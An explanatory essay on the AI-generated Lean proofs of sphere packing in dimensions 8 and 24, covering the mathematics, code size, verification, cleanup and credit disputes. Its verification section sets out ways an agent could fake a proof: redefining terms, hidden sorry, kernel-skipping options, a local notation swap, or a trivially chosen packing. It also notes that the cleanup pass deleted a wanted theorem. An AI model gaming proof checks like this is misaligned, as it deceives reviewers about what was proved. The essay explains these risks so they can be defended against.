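In dimension 24, ψ_S is again built from theta functions, but with a new formula. The first inequality implies that f is negative or zero beyond distance 2. The second implies that f̂ is nonnegative, but only for distances down to √2.

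The trouble comes from the lengths of the lattice vectors. In E8 the shortest have length √2, while the Leech lattice has none shorter than 2. The sine factor is zero at √2 in both cases. In dimension 24, however, f and f̂ both equal 1/156 at that distance, so the integral that multiplies the sine has to blow up there. For r = |x| greater than √2,

f̂(r) = sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ B(t) exp(−πr²t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞

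where B(t) is a positive multiple of t¹⁰(φ(i/t) − (432/π²)·ψ_S(i/t)). As t grows, B(t) approaches

C(t) = (t/39 − 10/(117π))·exp(2πt)

with an error that grows no faster than a multiple of t. When r is below √2, the factor exp(−πr²t) is too weak to tame this growth and the integral diverges. Cohn and colleagues note that this complication does not arise in dimension 8.

Their remedy is to subtract C(t) from B(t) for t ≥ 1 and deal with it separately. For r > √2 the subtracted part contributes

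((10 − 3π)(2 − r²) + 3) / (117π²(r² − 2)²) · exp(−π(r² − 2))

This formula still makes sense for r < √2, where it is positive because 10 is greater than 3π. The remaining integral converges for every r > 0 and is nonnegative if B(t) ≥ C(t) whenever t ≥ 1, which is the third inequality.

### From computer algebra to a Lean proof

Cohn and colleagues proved all three inequalities with the algebra program PARI/GP. To show that φ(it) < 0 for t ≥ 1, for instance, they multiplied by Δ² and expanded in powers of q = exp(−2πt), which is less than 1/535 in this range. The terms from q⁵⁰ onwards add up to at most 10⁻⁵⁰·q⁶. Adding that bound to the first 50 terms gives a polynomial, and Sturm's theorem, an exact method for counting a polynomial's roots in an interval, shows that it never changes sign. For t below 1, they substituted 1/t, which introduces factors of t and π, and replaced π with fractions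 accurate to ten decimal places.

Lean cannot accept PARI/GP's output as proof, so following the paper literally would mean proving the bounds on the coefficients in Lean and then giving a checkable proof that each polynomial keeps its sign.

Lee's algebraic proof, which the dimension-8 team had adopted, also covers dimension 24 and was an easier source to follow. For the second inequality, Lee uses the same monotone-ratio argument as in dimension 8, with 432/π² as the limit. For the third, Lee replaces the exponential with an expression in Δ and again finds a monotone function. The dimension-8 project already had Lean code for the derivatives and positivity arguments in this method. Gauss could have found Lee's paper through the dimension-8 blueprint or its own searches, so I would be a little surprised if it had copied the numerical proof instead.

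The route Gauss took remains undocumented. The Sphere Packing Project's *The Story* promised a second post with technical details of what people and Gauss had done in both dimensions, but no such account seems to have appeared for dimension 24. The April paper by Hariharan and colleagues is about dimension 8. Hariharan (2026), an August lecture in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, discusses the project under the heading "Canonising a Verification".

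### Optimality or uniqueness

The published theorem covers both optimality and uniqueness among periodic packings. Han has said that the background Gauss had to formalize included the uniqueness of the Leech lattice. Optimality doesn't need that result, because the two facts about the lattice and the bound from the magic function are enough to establish the density.

The rest of the theorem does need it. Suppose that a periodic packing with centres at least 2 apart reaches the maximum density. Then every term that the Cohn–Elkies argument discards must be zero. Beyond distance 2, f vanishes only at √6, √8, √10 and so on, so every squared distance between centres is an even integer (4 at the least). Put one centre at the origin. For any two other centres u and v,

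⟨u, v⟩ = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²)/2

is an integer. The integer combinations of the centres therefore form a lattice in which all inner products are integers, and such a lattice has at most one point per unit volume. The centres alone already have that density, so they must fill the whole lattice. A theorem of John Conway then identifies it: up to rotation and reflection, the Leech lattice is the only lattice in dimension 24 with one point per unit volume, even squared lengths and no nonzero vector shorter than 2.

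In *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices*, Cohn and Kumar proved in 2009 that the Leech lattice is the unique densest lattice in dimension 24. They also showed that no packing of any kind could be denser than the Leech lattice by a factor of more than 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰, a margin that the magic function later eliminated.

In its announcement, Math, Inc. claims only that the two lattices are optimal, meaning that no packing is denser. Han's remark suggests that Gauss also formalized at least one uniqueness result. The public descriptions don't make clear whether that result is part of the final theorem or a side result, like the one on modular forms that Gauss proved in dimension 8.

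### One week or two

According to the announcement, the run took two weeks. Lichtman's talk abstract, *Scaling up autoformalization* (2026), instead places the work in "the subsequent week" after dimension 8. The public announcements, on 23 February and 2 March, were seven days apart, so Lichtman may have been counting from one to the other.

The run probably ended before the announcement of 23 February. According to the maintainers' history, the sorry-free proof for dimension 24 arrived while they were still checking the dimension-8 code, before they agreed to a joint announcement. Han's request on 30 January came 24 days before the announcement, which left enough time for a two-week run. The abstract is also imprecise about scale. It credits Gauss with increasing code generation by three orders of magnitude in a year, but the company's own list goes from 3,500 lines to about 200,000, a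 factor of 57. Two weeks is the better figure for the length of the run, though it relies on the company's account.

### Which lines belong to dimension 24

Some reports attribute the whole repository to the second proof. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), for example, gives the dimension-24 case as over 200,000 lines. The other figures show that this is roughly the total for both dimensions:

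| Lines | What they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | The project before Gauss's five-day run | Hariharan and colleagues |
| 80,000, cut to 60,000 | Dimension 8, including the earlier code | Hariharan and colleagues |
| 70,000 | The total before dimension 24 | Math, Inc. |
| About 120,000 | Dimension 24 | Poiroux, in Scientific American |
| About 200,000 | Both dimensions, as released | Math, Inc. |

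Subtracting 70,000 from 200,000 leaves 130,000, close enough to Poiroux's 120,000 given the rounding. The origin of the 70,000 is less clear, since it falls between the lengths of the long and short versions of the dimension-8 code. In February, Christopher Birkbeck put the dimension-8 pull request at about 50,000 lines, which would make 70,000 when added to the original 20,000. But a pull request can also delete lines, so the match may be a coincidence.

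The 200,000 lines also include code from before January, about a tenth of the total, which was written over the previous two years. Math, Inc. writes that "a three-week effort" with Gauss now reaches a scale that used to take years. The five days and two weeks add up to nearly three weeks, without counting those two earlier years.

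## Checking that the Lean proof proves the theorem

A mathematician can rely on the dimension-8 result without reading 60,000 lines of Lean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Programs can do most of the proof checking, but someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it to check their meaning. Here, the statement and definitions fit on a page.

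### The checks before the announcement

After Jesse Han's visit on 30 January, the maintainers reviewed Gauss's code in a private repository. According to the Lean community's history, they confirmed that none of the definitions had changed and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also ran "cursory checks" for metaprogramming hacks, in which code interferes with Lean itself. David Renshaw, an engineer at the institute Avigad directs, ran the program lean4checker and made several manual checks, which the history does not describe.

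An agent that can edit the whole project could easily cheat by changing the definition of "density" without touching the text of the main theorem. Comparing the definitions guards against this, and anyone can repeat the comparison because Gauss started from a public version of the code. It makes sense to use the released files, because Auguste Poiroux merged them with the team's newer work by hand.

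Checking the right copy of the code also matters. Three days after the announcement, Martin Dvořák opened the project's main branch and found that the proof of the main theorem was still `sorry`. In Hariharan's thread, Christopher Birkbeck directed Dvořák to the pull request with Gauss's code.

### What the axiom list reveals

Lean accepts a theorem even if a lemma it relies on contains `sorry`. One command lists everything that a theorem assumes without proof, however deep in the code it is. For a proof that uses all three standard axioms, the result looks like this:

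```lean
#print axioms SpherePacking.MainTheorem
-- 'SpherePacking.MainTheorem' depends on axioms:
--   [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The axiom `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` allows constructions that treat different objects as equal, such as clock arithmetic, where 13 and 1 are the same. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be nonempty, even if nobody can say which one. Ordinary mathematics and mathlib both use all three freely.

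A hidden `sorry` would add `sorryAx` to the list, and any axiom invented by Gauss would appear under its own name. The list also shows whether a proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result. In Lean 4.28.0, the version Gauss's code uses, such a proof depends on the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`.

### Tampering

Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of the available definitions and theorems. A theorem normally enters it only after the kernel has checked the proof. But tactics are programs, and Lean gives them a lot of freedom. In a discussion on the Lean users' forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), Shreyas Srinivas explained that a malicious author could use this freedom to sneak in a proof of a falsehood. Such a theorem may not appear in the axiom list, because it looks like a theorem, not an axiom.

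lean4checker is a defence against this. It reads the theorems and proofs that Lean saved when it compiled the project and passes them through the kernel again. An inserted theorem with a bad proof then fails. However, lean4checker does not replace the axiom list, because the kernel has no objection to an axiom. Jason Rute noted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that lean4checker had missed a faulty proof from the company DeepSeek, which printing the axioms would have caught.

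With the option `--fresh`, lean4checker rechecks everything the chosen file imports, including mathlib. Without it, the user can check selected files and trust the rest. The sphere-packing proof is spread over many files, so checking only the last one would cover very little of it. The maintainers don't say whether Renshaw used `--fresh`.

Searching for metaprogramming by eye is harder in this project than in most, because some of it is legitimate. The team wrote two tactics of its own, and Gauss corrected one of them, `norm_numI`, so a reviewer has to read such code to see what it does. A text search easily finds some tricks, such as the setting `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check.

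One kind of trick passes both the axiom list and lean4checker. In this invented example, the main theorem has exactly the same text as the real one:

```lean
local notation "SpherePackingConstant" => fun (_ : ℕ) => E8Packing.density

theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
  SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := rfl
```

The first line makes Lean interpret `SpherePackingConstant` as a function that ignores the dimension and returns the density of E8. The theorem then states that the density of E8 equals itself, which `rfl` proves. The original definition remains unchanged in another file. Nothing suggests that Gauss did anything like this, but only a check of how Lean interprets the statement would rule it out.

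### Comparing with a trusted statement

*SafeVerify* does this kind of check. The user writes a target file that contains the trusted definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The program compares Lean's internal form of the theorem in the two files, so it would reject the substitution above. It also compares the bodies of the definitions, replays the submitted proofs through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms.

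A version of *SafeVerify* exists for Trinity's proof of de Bruijn's bound, but by default it does not replay imported files. In the thread that Poiroux opened in September 2025, Rute asked whether it could handle the many files of the prime number theorem project, and suggested combining them into one file.

The Lean Language Reference now recommends a newer tool, comparator, for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Comparator compiles the submitted code in a sandbox, so the code can't tamper with the rest of the machine, and compares every definition the statement depends on. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several kernels.

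Checking the proof with a second kernel protects against bugs in Lean's own kernel. lean4checker uses Lean's kernel, so a false proof that gets through once because of a bug will probably get through again. nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean, are separate kernels, and a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. The maintainers mention neither a second kernel nor SafeVerify. It would be very surprising if a kernel bug had let an error through in this particular proof, but the code is public and anyone can run the extra checks.

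### Reading the theorem aloud

The main theorem is `SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`. In English, the sphere packing constant in dimension 8 equals the density of the E8 packing. To know what that means in Lean, one has to follow the names back to their definitions, which Hariharan and colleagues print almost in full:

| Lean name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `SpherePackingConstant d` | The supremum of `density` over all packings in dimension d |
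| `density` | The limit superior of `finiteDensity` as the radius R grows |
| `finiteDensity` | The share of a ball of radius R around the origin that the packing fills |
| `balls` | The union of the open balls around the centres, with radius half the separation |
| `SpherePacking d` | A set of centres and a positive separation, with distinct centres at least that far apart |
| `E8Packing` | The packing with separation √2 whose centres are the points of `E8Lattice` |
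| `E8Lattice` | The points whose coordinates are all integers or all halves of odd integers, with an even sum |

Everything below this level, such as volume and distance, comes from mathlib, but the theorem's meaning still depends on which mathlib notions the team chose. The centres belong to `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d)`, which has the usual distance. The simpler type `Fin d → ℝ` also contains lists of d real numbers, but mathlib measures distance there by the largest difference in any one coordinate. With that distance, balls would be cubes, which fill space without gaps, so the constant would be 1.

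The statement is also easier to check because the densities are elements of `ℝ≥0∞`, the nonnegative real numbers together with infinity, where every set has a supremum. In the ordinary real numbers, Lean defines the supremum of an unbounded set to be 0, so the reader would have to check that every set whose supremum is taken is bounded.

The theorem also has no assumptions, which rules out another common fault, assumptions that contradict each other. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives the example of a Lean theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which states that p is odd if p is prime and p = 4. Lean accepts the proof because 4 is not prime, but the theorem doesn't show that any prime is odd.

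### How a faulty definition would mislead

If `SpherePacking` lacked the separation condition, balls of radius 5 centred at every point with whole-number coordinates would count as a packing. They would overlap and cover all of space, so the constant would be 1. A theorem stating this would have a valid proof, and a reader who saw only its name might conclude that equal balls can fill eight-dimensional space without overlapping.

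With this mistake, though, Gauss could not have proved the actual project's main theorem. The density of E8 would still be about 0.2537, so the theorem would state that 1 = 0.2537.

A mistake that changes both sides is more dangerous, and the blueprint contains one. *Sphere packings*, from Sphere Packing in Lean, gives the balls radius r instead of r/2, although their centres may be only r apart. Suppose the Lean code had done the same. If no further centre can be added to a set, every point of space is less than r from some centre, so the balls would cover everything and the constant would be 1. The balls in the E8 packing would have radius √2, and they would also cover everything because no point is further than 1 from E8. The main theorem would then state that 1 = 1, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

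The main theorem doesn't mention the number π⁴/384, but Sphere Packing in Lean's *The E8 lattice* has a separate theorem that the E8 packing has this density. That theorem would be false if the balls had the wrong radius, so it is a good test of how the packing is defined. Together, the two theorems show that the sphere packing constant in dimension 8 is π⁴/384, a statement that does not depend on the definition of E8.

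Of all the definitions, an error in that of E8 matters least. If a mistyped coordinate condition had defined another lattice, its packing would be less dense, since E8 is the only densest periodic packing up to scaling, rotation and reflection. The main theorem would then be false, and Lean should have rejected any proof of it. A reader with limited time is therefore better off checking the definitions behind `SpherePackingConstant`.

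It also helps to compare those definitions with Kim Morrison's in *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, which states the three-dimensional problem in Lean with arbitrary sets of centres and the same limit superior. Morrison fixes the radius of the balls at 1, while the sphere-packing team lets the separation vary. The team's scaling lemma shows that this difference does not affect the density.

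### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers every packing, including irregular ones, but it does not establish that E8 is the only densest one. That claim would be false unless restricted to periodic packings, because removing one ball from the E8 packing gives a different packing with the same density. Density is defined as a limit, which one ball does not affect. A formal uniqueness theorem would need its own statement and a definition of when two periodic packings count as the same.

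### Why dimension 24 needed a fresh review

In dimension 8, people had written every definition in the table before the January run and had used them in proofs for many months. The reviewers only had to confirm that Gauss had not changed them. The 161 definitions in the new code appear in the proof but not in the statement, so they can't change what the theorem means. A bad definition there could make the code awkward or leave Gauss stuck, as misformalized lemmas sometimes did in the prime number theorem run.

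The dimension 24 proof reuses the definition of `SpherePackingConstant`, but nobody had defined the Leech lattice or its packing for the project beforehand. A reader has to check that the final theorem is about `SpherePackingConstant 24` and read the new definitions on the other side of the equation.

A mistyped Leech lattice would make the theorem false, as with E8, but a definition can also make the theorem trivial. Every dimension has a packing that attains the sphere packing constant. An agent could prove this, use `Classical.choice` to pick such a packing, and name it `LeechPacking`. The theorem would then hold without any of the work in the paper by Cohn and colleagues. An explicit list of conditions on the coordinates rules this out, as does a proof that the packing's density is π¹²/12!.

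If Gauss also formalized uniqueness, that statement needs the closest reading, because too loose a definition of "the same packing" would make any two packings count as the same and uniqueness trivial. The axiom list also needs another look, because the Golay code involves checking 4,096 subsets, and native evaluation is a tempting way to do that.

The maintainers describe their checks only for dimension 8. Scientific American reported that the 24-dimensional code "has since been verified", but there is no public account of who read the new definitions.

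### A correct proof and the intended proof

Hariharan and colleagues call the dimension-8 proof "correct" and explain in a footnote that this means the Lean kernel verified it. That check does not show how Gauss proved the theorem. As of their April 2026 paper, they were still investigating how closely the code follows the intended argument, and they expected that new proofs might replace parts of it.

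Even finding a particular step took some effort. On the day of the announcement, Thomas Browning wanted to see how Gauss had handled the awkward contour, but whole folders had replaced the two files where he expected to find the answer. Bhavik Mehta posted a link to the right line for one of the two eigenfunctions. The next day, Renshaw suggested that the project's leaders write a commentary on the code, like the books in which experts analyse AlphaZero's chess games.

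Lean can help with part of this, since one can list every lemma a theorem depends on. The team planned to name the two final inequalities `FG_inequality_1` and `FG_inequality_2`, so one could look for those names in the list. But Gauss might have proved the same inequalities under other names, or used the planned names with a different method. Someone who knows the mathematics has to read the proofs to find out.

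The Lean code verifies Viazovska's theorem whichever route Gauss took. But if Gauss used Lee's algebraic proof, as the blueprint does, the code doesn't check her numerical estimates and would not have exposed an error in them.

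## Cleaning the code and disputing whether the project was finished

After the February announcement, the complete proof for dimension 8 stayed in a pull request, outside the project's main branch. In their history for The Sphere Packing Project, the maintainers praised the scale, mathematical sophistication and even the quality of Gauss's code, but they didn't consider it ready to merge. Much of the remaining work was cleaning up the code, but people also disagreed about whether Gauss had finished the project, which depends on what the project was for.

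### Definitions without an API

Of the 161 new definitions that Codex counted in the pull request, almost none had an API, the basic lemmas that let people use a definition without unfolding it, as Christopher Birkbeck reported in Hariharan's discussion thread. One of them is the right half of the complex plane. Here it is with two lemmas of the kind that a person might add (Gauss did not write the lemmas):

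```lean
def rightHalfPlane : Set ℂ := {u : ℂ | 0 < u.re}

lemma mem_rightHalfPlane {u : ℂ} : u ∈ rightHalfPlane ↔ 0 < u.re := Iff.rfl

lemma isOpen_rightHalfPlane : IsOpen rightHalfPlane :=
  isOpen_lt continuous_const Complex.continuous_re
```

The first lemma restates membership in the set as an inequality. The second states that the set is open, which many theorems in complex analysis require. Without these lemmas, every proof that needs either fact has to unfold the definition and start from the inequality. Kevin Buzzard remarked that such definitions arguably help to organize the code but otherwise make life harder. The definition in Gauss's code also has the attribute `@[expose]`, which makes its body visible in other files. Proofs in those files can then depend on exactly how the definition is written, so changing it later may break them.

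Birkbeck found one definition with a basic API, `cuspWidth`. A modular form for the full group of substitutions repeats with period 1. A smaller group may not contain the shift z → z + 1, and then its forms can have a longer period. The fourth power of the theta function θ₀₀, for example, has period 2, so its series uses powers of exp(πiz) instead of exp(2πiz). The width is the length of the shortest shift in the group. Slightly shortened, Gauss's definition and first lemma are:

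```lean
def cuspWidth : ℝ := (G Γ).strictWidthInfty

lemma cuspWidth_pos (hΓ : Γ.index ≠ 0) : 0 < cuspWidth (Γ := Γ) := by
  simpa [cuspWidth] using Subgroup.strictWidthInfty_pos (𝒢 := G Γ)
```

Here Γ is a group of 2 × 2 integer matrices with determinant 1, and `G Γ` is the same group with the matrix entries treated as real numbers. The definition gives a new name to a function already in mathlib. Gauss proved the lemma by replacing the new name with the old one and citing mathlib's lemma. Two further lemmas state that the width is a period of the group and of the full group.

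Birkbeck called `cuspWidth` a worse version of mathlib's `Subgroup.widthInfty`, because mathlib's definition also covers groups of real matrices. `cuspWidth` cannot handle even a function as simple as E₄(2z), which has period ½, because the matrix for the shift z → z + ½ has an entry that is not a whole number. Birkbeck thought AI systems still struggled to make a definition more general than their immediate goal required.

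### Repetition and uneven proofs

Hariharan and colleagues describe a similar narrowness in the proofs. Gauss tended to write out a repeated argument again where a person would often turn it into a lemma. Some of its proofs run to hundreds of lines, as in the prime number theorem code, where Matthew Ballard had remarked on the "monster proof bodies". Others prove trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. The long proofs take longer to compile, and when a mathlib change breaks one, a maintainer has to work through it to repair it.

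Gauss also proved special cases of results that mathlib already had. The Fourier transforms of Gaussians show what this costs. In dimension 8, for any complex number b with positive real part, the transform of exp(−πb|x|²) is

b⁻⁴ exp(−π|t|²/b)

Setting b = −iz gives z⁻⁴ exp(πi|t|²·(−1/z)), the formula used to prove that â = a. In dimension d the power of b is −d/2, so one general theorem also covers dimension 24. A lemma about one particular value of b covers only that value, so the next proof needs another lemma.

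### The automatic clean-up

Gauss did the first round of tidying itself, cutting the dimension-8 code from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Math, Inc. reports that the code for both dimensions peaked at 500,000 lines and came down to about 200,000. If the dimension-8 code never exceeded 80,000 lines, the rest must have reached at least 420,000 and shrunk to about a third of that.

Removing repetition can make code much shorter. If a ten-line argument occurs six times, writing it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time takes 16 lines instead of 60. The code also becomes easier to maintain, since a correction to the lemma takes effect everywhere.

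But shortening the code can also remove useful results. The cleanup pass in dimension 8 deleted the finite-dimensionality theorem for modular forms, which the main proof did not need but the team wanted for mathlib. An agent that aims only to keep the main theorem and reduce the line count has reason to delete such a result.

Hariharan and colleagues write that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up and shortening it. They give no running time for the cleanup, so it is unclear how much harder it was. A plausible reason for the difference is that Lean can immediately check whether a proof works, but no program can check whether a lemma is general enough or whether a reader will understand it.

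### Why the team set pull request #341 aside

The day after the announcement, the maintainers held a special packathon to plan the remaining work. They judged Gauss's pull request, number 341, too long to merge and marked it as a draft so that nobody would merge it by accident. According to the plan Hariharan posted afterwards, Math, Inc. would divide the pull request into three drafts: modular forms for Birkbeck to review, the magic function for Hariharan, and the inequalities for Seewoo Lee.

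The team did not plan to merge these drafts either. Volunteers would take a few related lemmas from one draft, edit them and submit them as a pull request, preferably of a few hundred lines and never more than 1,000. A new definition had to come with its API. After each merge, Math, Inc. would update the remaining draft. Gauss's pull request had roughly 50,000 lines, so it would take at least 50 of these smaller pull requests, or about 170 at 300 lines each. Hariharan also resumed reviewing older pull requests, to merge those that were better than Gauss's version of the same result.

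Two days later, Auguste Poiroux reported that the split was difficult. The three parts depended on one another's new material, so it was hard to separate them and still have everything compile. Gauss's code also used a newer version of Lean and the module system, which the main branch had not yet adopted. Poiroux proposed either stacking the three parts in order, which would delay the later ones, or making them more independent with placeholders.

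`sorry` placeholders work well for theorems, because other proofs use only a theorem's statement. Volunteers can assume that the function *a* is an eigenfunction, for instance, and prove it later. Placeholders work badly for definitions, because if the definition of *a* is `sorry`, Lean has no formula for *a*, and nobody can calculate its values or prove that it vanishes at a lattice point. Birkbeck agreed that the main branch should move to the module system first, and expected that some pull requests would still have to wait for others.

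By April, Hariharan and colleagues were calling pull request #341 an archived artifact, meaning a complete proof kept for reference while the team rebuilt the project in smaller pieces. They planned to prove the final inequalities in a separate pull request following Lee's algebraic argument. They also wanted to extend Gauss's contour argument to a broader class of paths, and said new proofs might replace other parts. Some of the theory was already available outside the project's repository, since mathlib now included the Eisenstein series E₂.

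The maintainers do not seem to have published a count of what they had merged by late 2026. Their April paper still treats the project as unfinished.

### What the project was for

Avigad objects strongly to calling the project done. The team wanted understanding and a reusable library, and he writes that the formalization by itself is "close to worthless". He reports that the project's leaders feared nobody would have a reason to improve the code if the project was claimed to be complete.

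Avigad wrote this after Gauss had finished, so the team's earlier statements are a useful check. When the project opened to the public in June 2025, Hariharan (2025) described it in *Announcements* as an attempt to formalise Viazovska's solution. By that description alone, Gauss had completed the task or come very close.

But the team was already interested in library building in October 2025, when Moritz Doll suggested a slick proof of the Poisson summation formula. Hariharan replied that the team was following a textbook proof that seemed more elementary. The textbook proof required extra results, which he welcomed as useful generalizations of mathlib and "a bit of library building". Lee's proof of the inequalities had also been chosen partly to build up the library.

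So Avigad describes the team's aims accurately, but "close to worthless" is an overstatement. Gauss's proof contains a working version of every missing step, including the contour argument that had delayed the volunteers. They can edit a proof that compiles, which is usually easier than finding one.

### A proof of the theorem or of Viazovska's argument

Philosophers have taken up the same dispute. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) ask what a formal proof establishes about the human proof it came from. Mathematicians often say that a correct informal proof has a corresponding formal one. On a thin reading of this claim, any formal proof of the same theorem counts. Such a proof confirms only the theorem, and the particular argument that someone wanted to check could still be wrong.

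Their example is a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiplying all the whole numbers up to N and adding 1 gives a number that is not divisible by any number from 2 to N. The mistake is to conclude that this number must be a larger prime. For N = 5 it is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is true and easy to prove in Lean, but a Lean proof of it doesn't make this argument valid.

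DeDeo and Duede therefore prefer a thick reading. The formal statement must adequately represent the original theorem, and the formal proof must follow the steps of the original argument, though it may reorder or subdivide them. The team's work before Gauss finished was already far more detailed than the original paper. DeDeo and Duede count about 1,362 formal declarations, against the paper's 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps 20 definitions. They see this detail as an advantage because a person can read and judge many small statements more easily than the code that proves them.

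DeDeo and Duede describe three ways to look for correspondence between the two proofs. People can compare the proofs' structure, trace how someone got from a step in one to a step in the other, or see whether one helps to explain the other. DeDeo and Duede interpret Avigad's complaint as an appeal to the second and third. In their view, a formalization of a theorem that nobody doubts is worthwhile only if the people making it revisit the mathematics and, ideally, come to understand it better.

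Outsiders largely cannot use the second way in Gauss's case. They know that Gauss had the blueprint, but Math, Inc. has not released the intermediate history that might show how Gauss used it. Anyone willing to read the code can still use the other two ways.

The argument gives good reason not to say that Gauss checked every step of Viazovska's paper. It does not show that a person had to write the Lean code, because a reader can also compare structures or learn from a proof after an AI system has written it. The human project would not have followed all of the original paper either, since it replaced the numerical part with Lee's algebra. Avigad and Hariharan both commented on a draft of DeDeo and Duede's paper, so the paper is not entirely independent of the people in the dispute.

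### Silence and credit

The sphere-packing team coordinated its work in public, and volunteers could reserve a task before starting it. Math, Inc. instead completed all the remaining tasks at once, without telling anyone. Avigad writes that the company chose to work in secret and calls the result a "drive-by proving", a phrase borrowed from Ballard.

Hariharan told Scientific American that the team was "to say the least, very surprised" to see the company finish something they had worked on for two years. The team had intended part of the formalization to be the basis of a student's undergraduate thesis, but Gauss completed that part first. In the discussion thread, Bryan Wang observed that formalization, unlike chess, is not a zero-sum game. That is true of the finished code, which anyone can study, but a student who needs an unproved result for a thesis can lose the topic when someone else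 proves it first.

Poiroux said the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on sphere packing at the same time. That explains the silence while it was rebuilding its system, but not why nobody told the team when work on dimension 8 resumed in January, while volunteers were still discussing the same gaps. Poiroux conceded that the silence might have looked like deliberate secrecy, said that "in the excitement" the company had not fully considered the consequences, and promised to be more careful.

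Credit mattered especially because most of the project's leaders were early in their careers. Several prominent members of the Lean community, including its maintainers, helped them respond. This led to a joint announcement in which Math, Inc. wrote that it had "helped" to verify the result and named the people behind the blueprint and the earlier code. In a talk abstract in March, Lichtman wrote that Gauss had "assisted" the team. In the small pull requests, contributors are to list Gauss as a co-author unless they discard its work completely.

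Math, Inc. also acknowledged that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story", and promised to help keep the code usable. It acted on this promise at first. That week Poiroux, who is also an author of the April paper, restored the deleted theorem and began splitting the pull request. Avigad called the community "cautiously optimistic", but added that one could see the team as making the best of a bad situation.

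The project's leaders objected to the silence, not to AI itself; they had been using AI systems for months. Even while describing their shock, they called Gauss's result "nothing short of extraordinary". They wanted further AI work to benefit the library as well as the theorem.

### Reuse in later projects

Within weeks, Gauss used its dimension-8 code for dimension 24, which was the first test of whether anyone could build on that code. Gauss evidently managed without the missing APIs. Birkbeck had joked that an AI system might not mind unfolding definitions all the time.

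A much larger test followed in September 2026, when Anthropic announced the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude had written 13 million lines in 11 days, more than five times as many as mathlib contains. The final proof uses 29,500 of the about 30,300 theorems they proved. Buzzard, who leads the community's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, concluded that such AI-written proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon". A year earlier he had feared that companies would leave behind poor code that nobody would tidy for mathlib.

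Buzzard's evidence was that the proof has many layers, with later theorems resting on earlier ones. This shows that AI agents can build on one another's work at a very large scale, but they needed good organization to do it. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, describes each statement in ordinary language and keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Agents can then find a result and use it without reading its proof.

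The Fermat proof is weaker evidence that people can maintain such code. About 7% of its lines, not counting boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. Anthropic published a written guide to the proof but did not announce a plan to merge it into mathlib. Merging all of it would take 13,000 pull requests under the sphere-packing team's limit of 1,000 lines per pull request.

Repetition also remained common in AI-written proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* compares 96 of OpenAI's formalization projects with mathlib. By one of its measures, OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the possible saving from reusing repeated pieces, and mathlib's achieve 73%. In the example of the ten-line argument, where the possible saving is 44 lines, these rates would leave about 46 and 28 lines respectively. For proofs that call no automation, the figures are 55% and 86%. The paper's main comparison is with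 OpenAI's code, not Gauss's, but the fault is the same one that Hariharan and colleagues describe.

Axiom Math, another AI company, planned from the start to tidy its code. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, describes a formal proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. (This was no longer the best bound by September 2026. MathWorld lists several newer results, including OpenAI's *Prime Gaps at Most 186*.) Mathematicians first wrote a blueprint, then the company's system, AxiomProver, produced the Lean proofs. In a third stage, which the company calls "curate and librarize", the team reviewed the code and used in-house tools to organize it into a library, PrimeGapsLib.

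Hariharan and Bhavik Mehta were both mathematical contributors to the project. Chen, Hariharan and colleagues wrote the accompanying blueprint under the same title. It assumes one major result without proof, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem about how evenly primes are distributed among remainders. AxiomProver's proofs also build on PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, the volunteer project whose members had spent months deciding how much of Gauss's prime number theorem code to keep.
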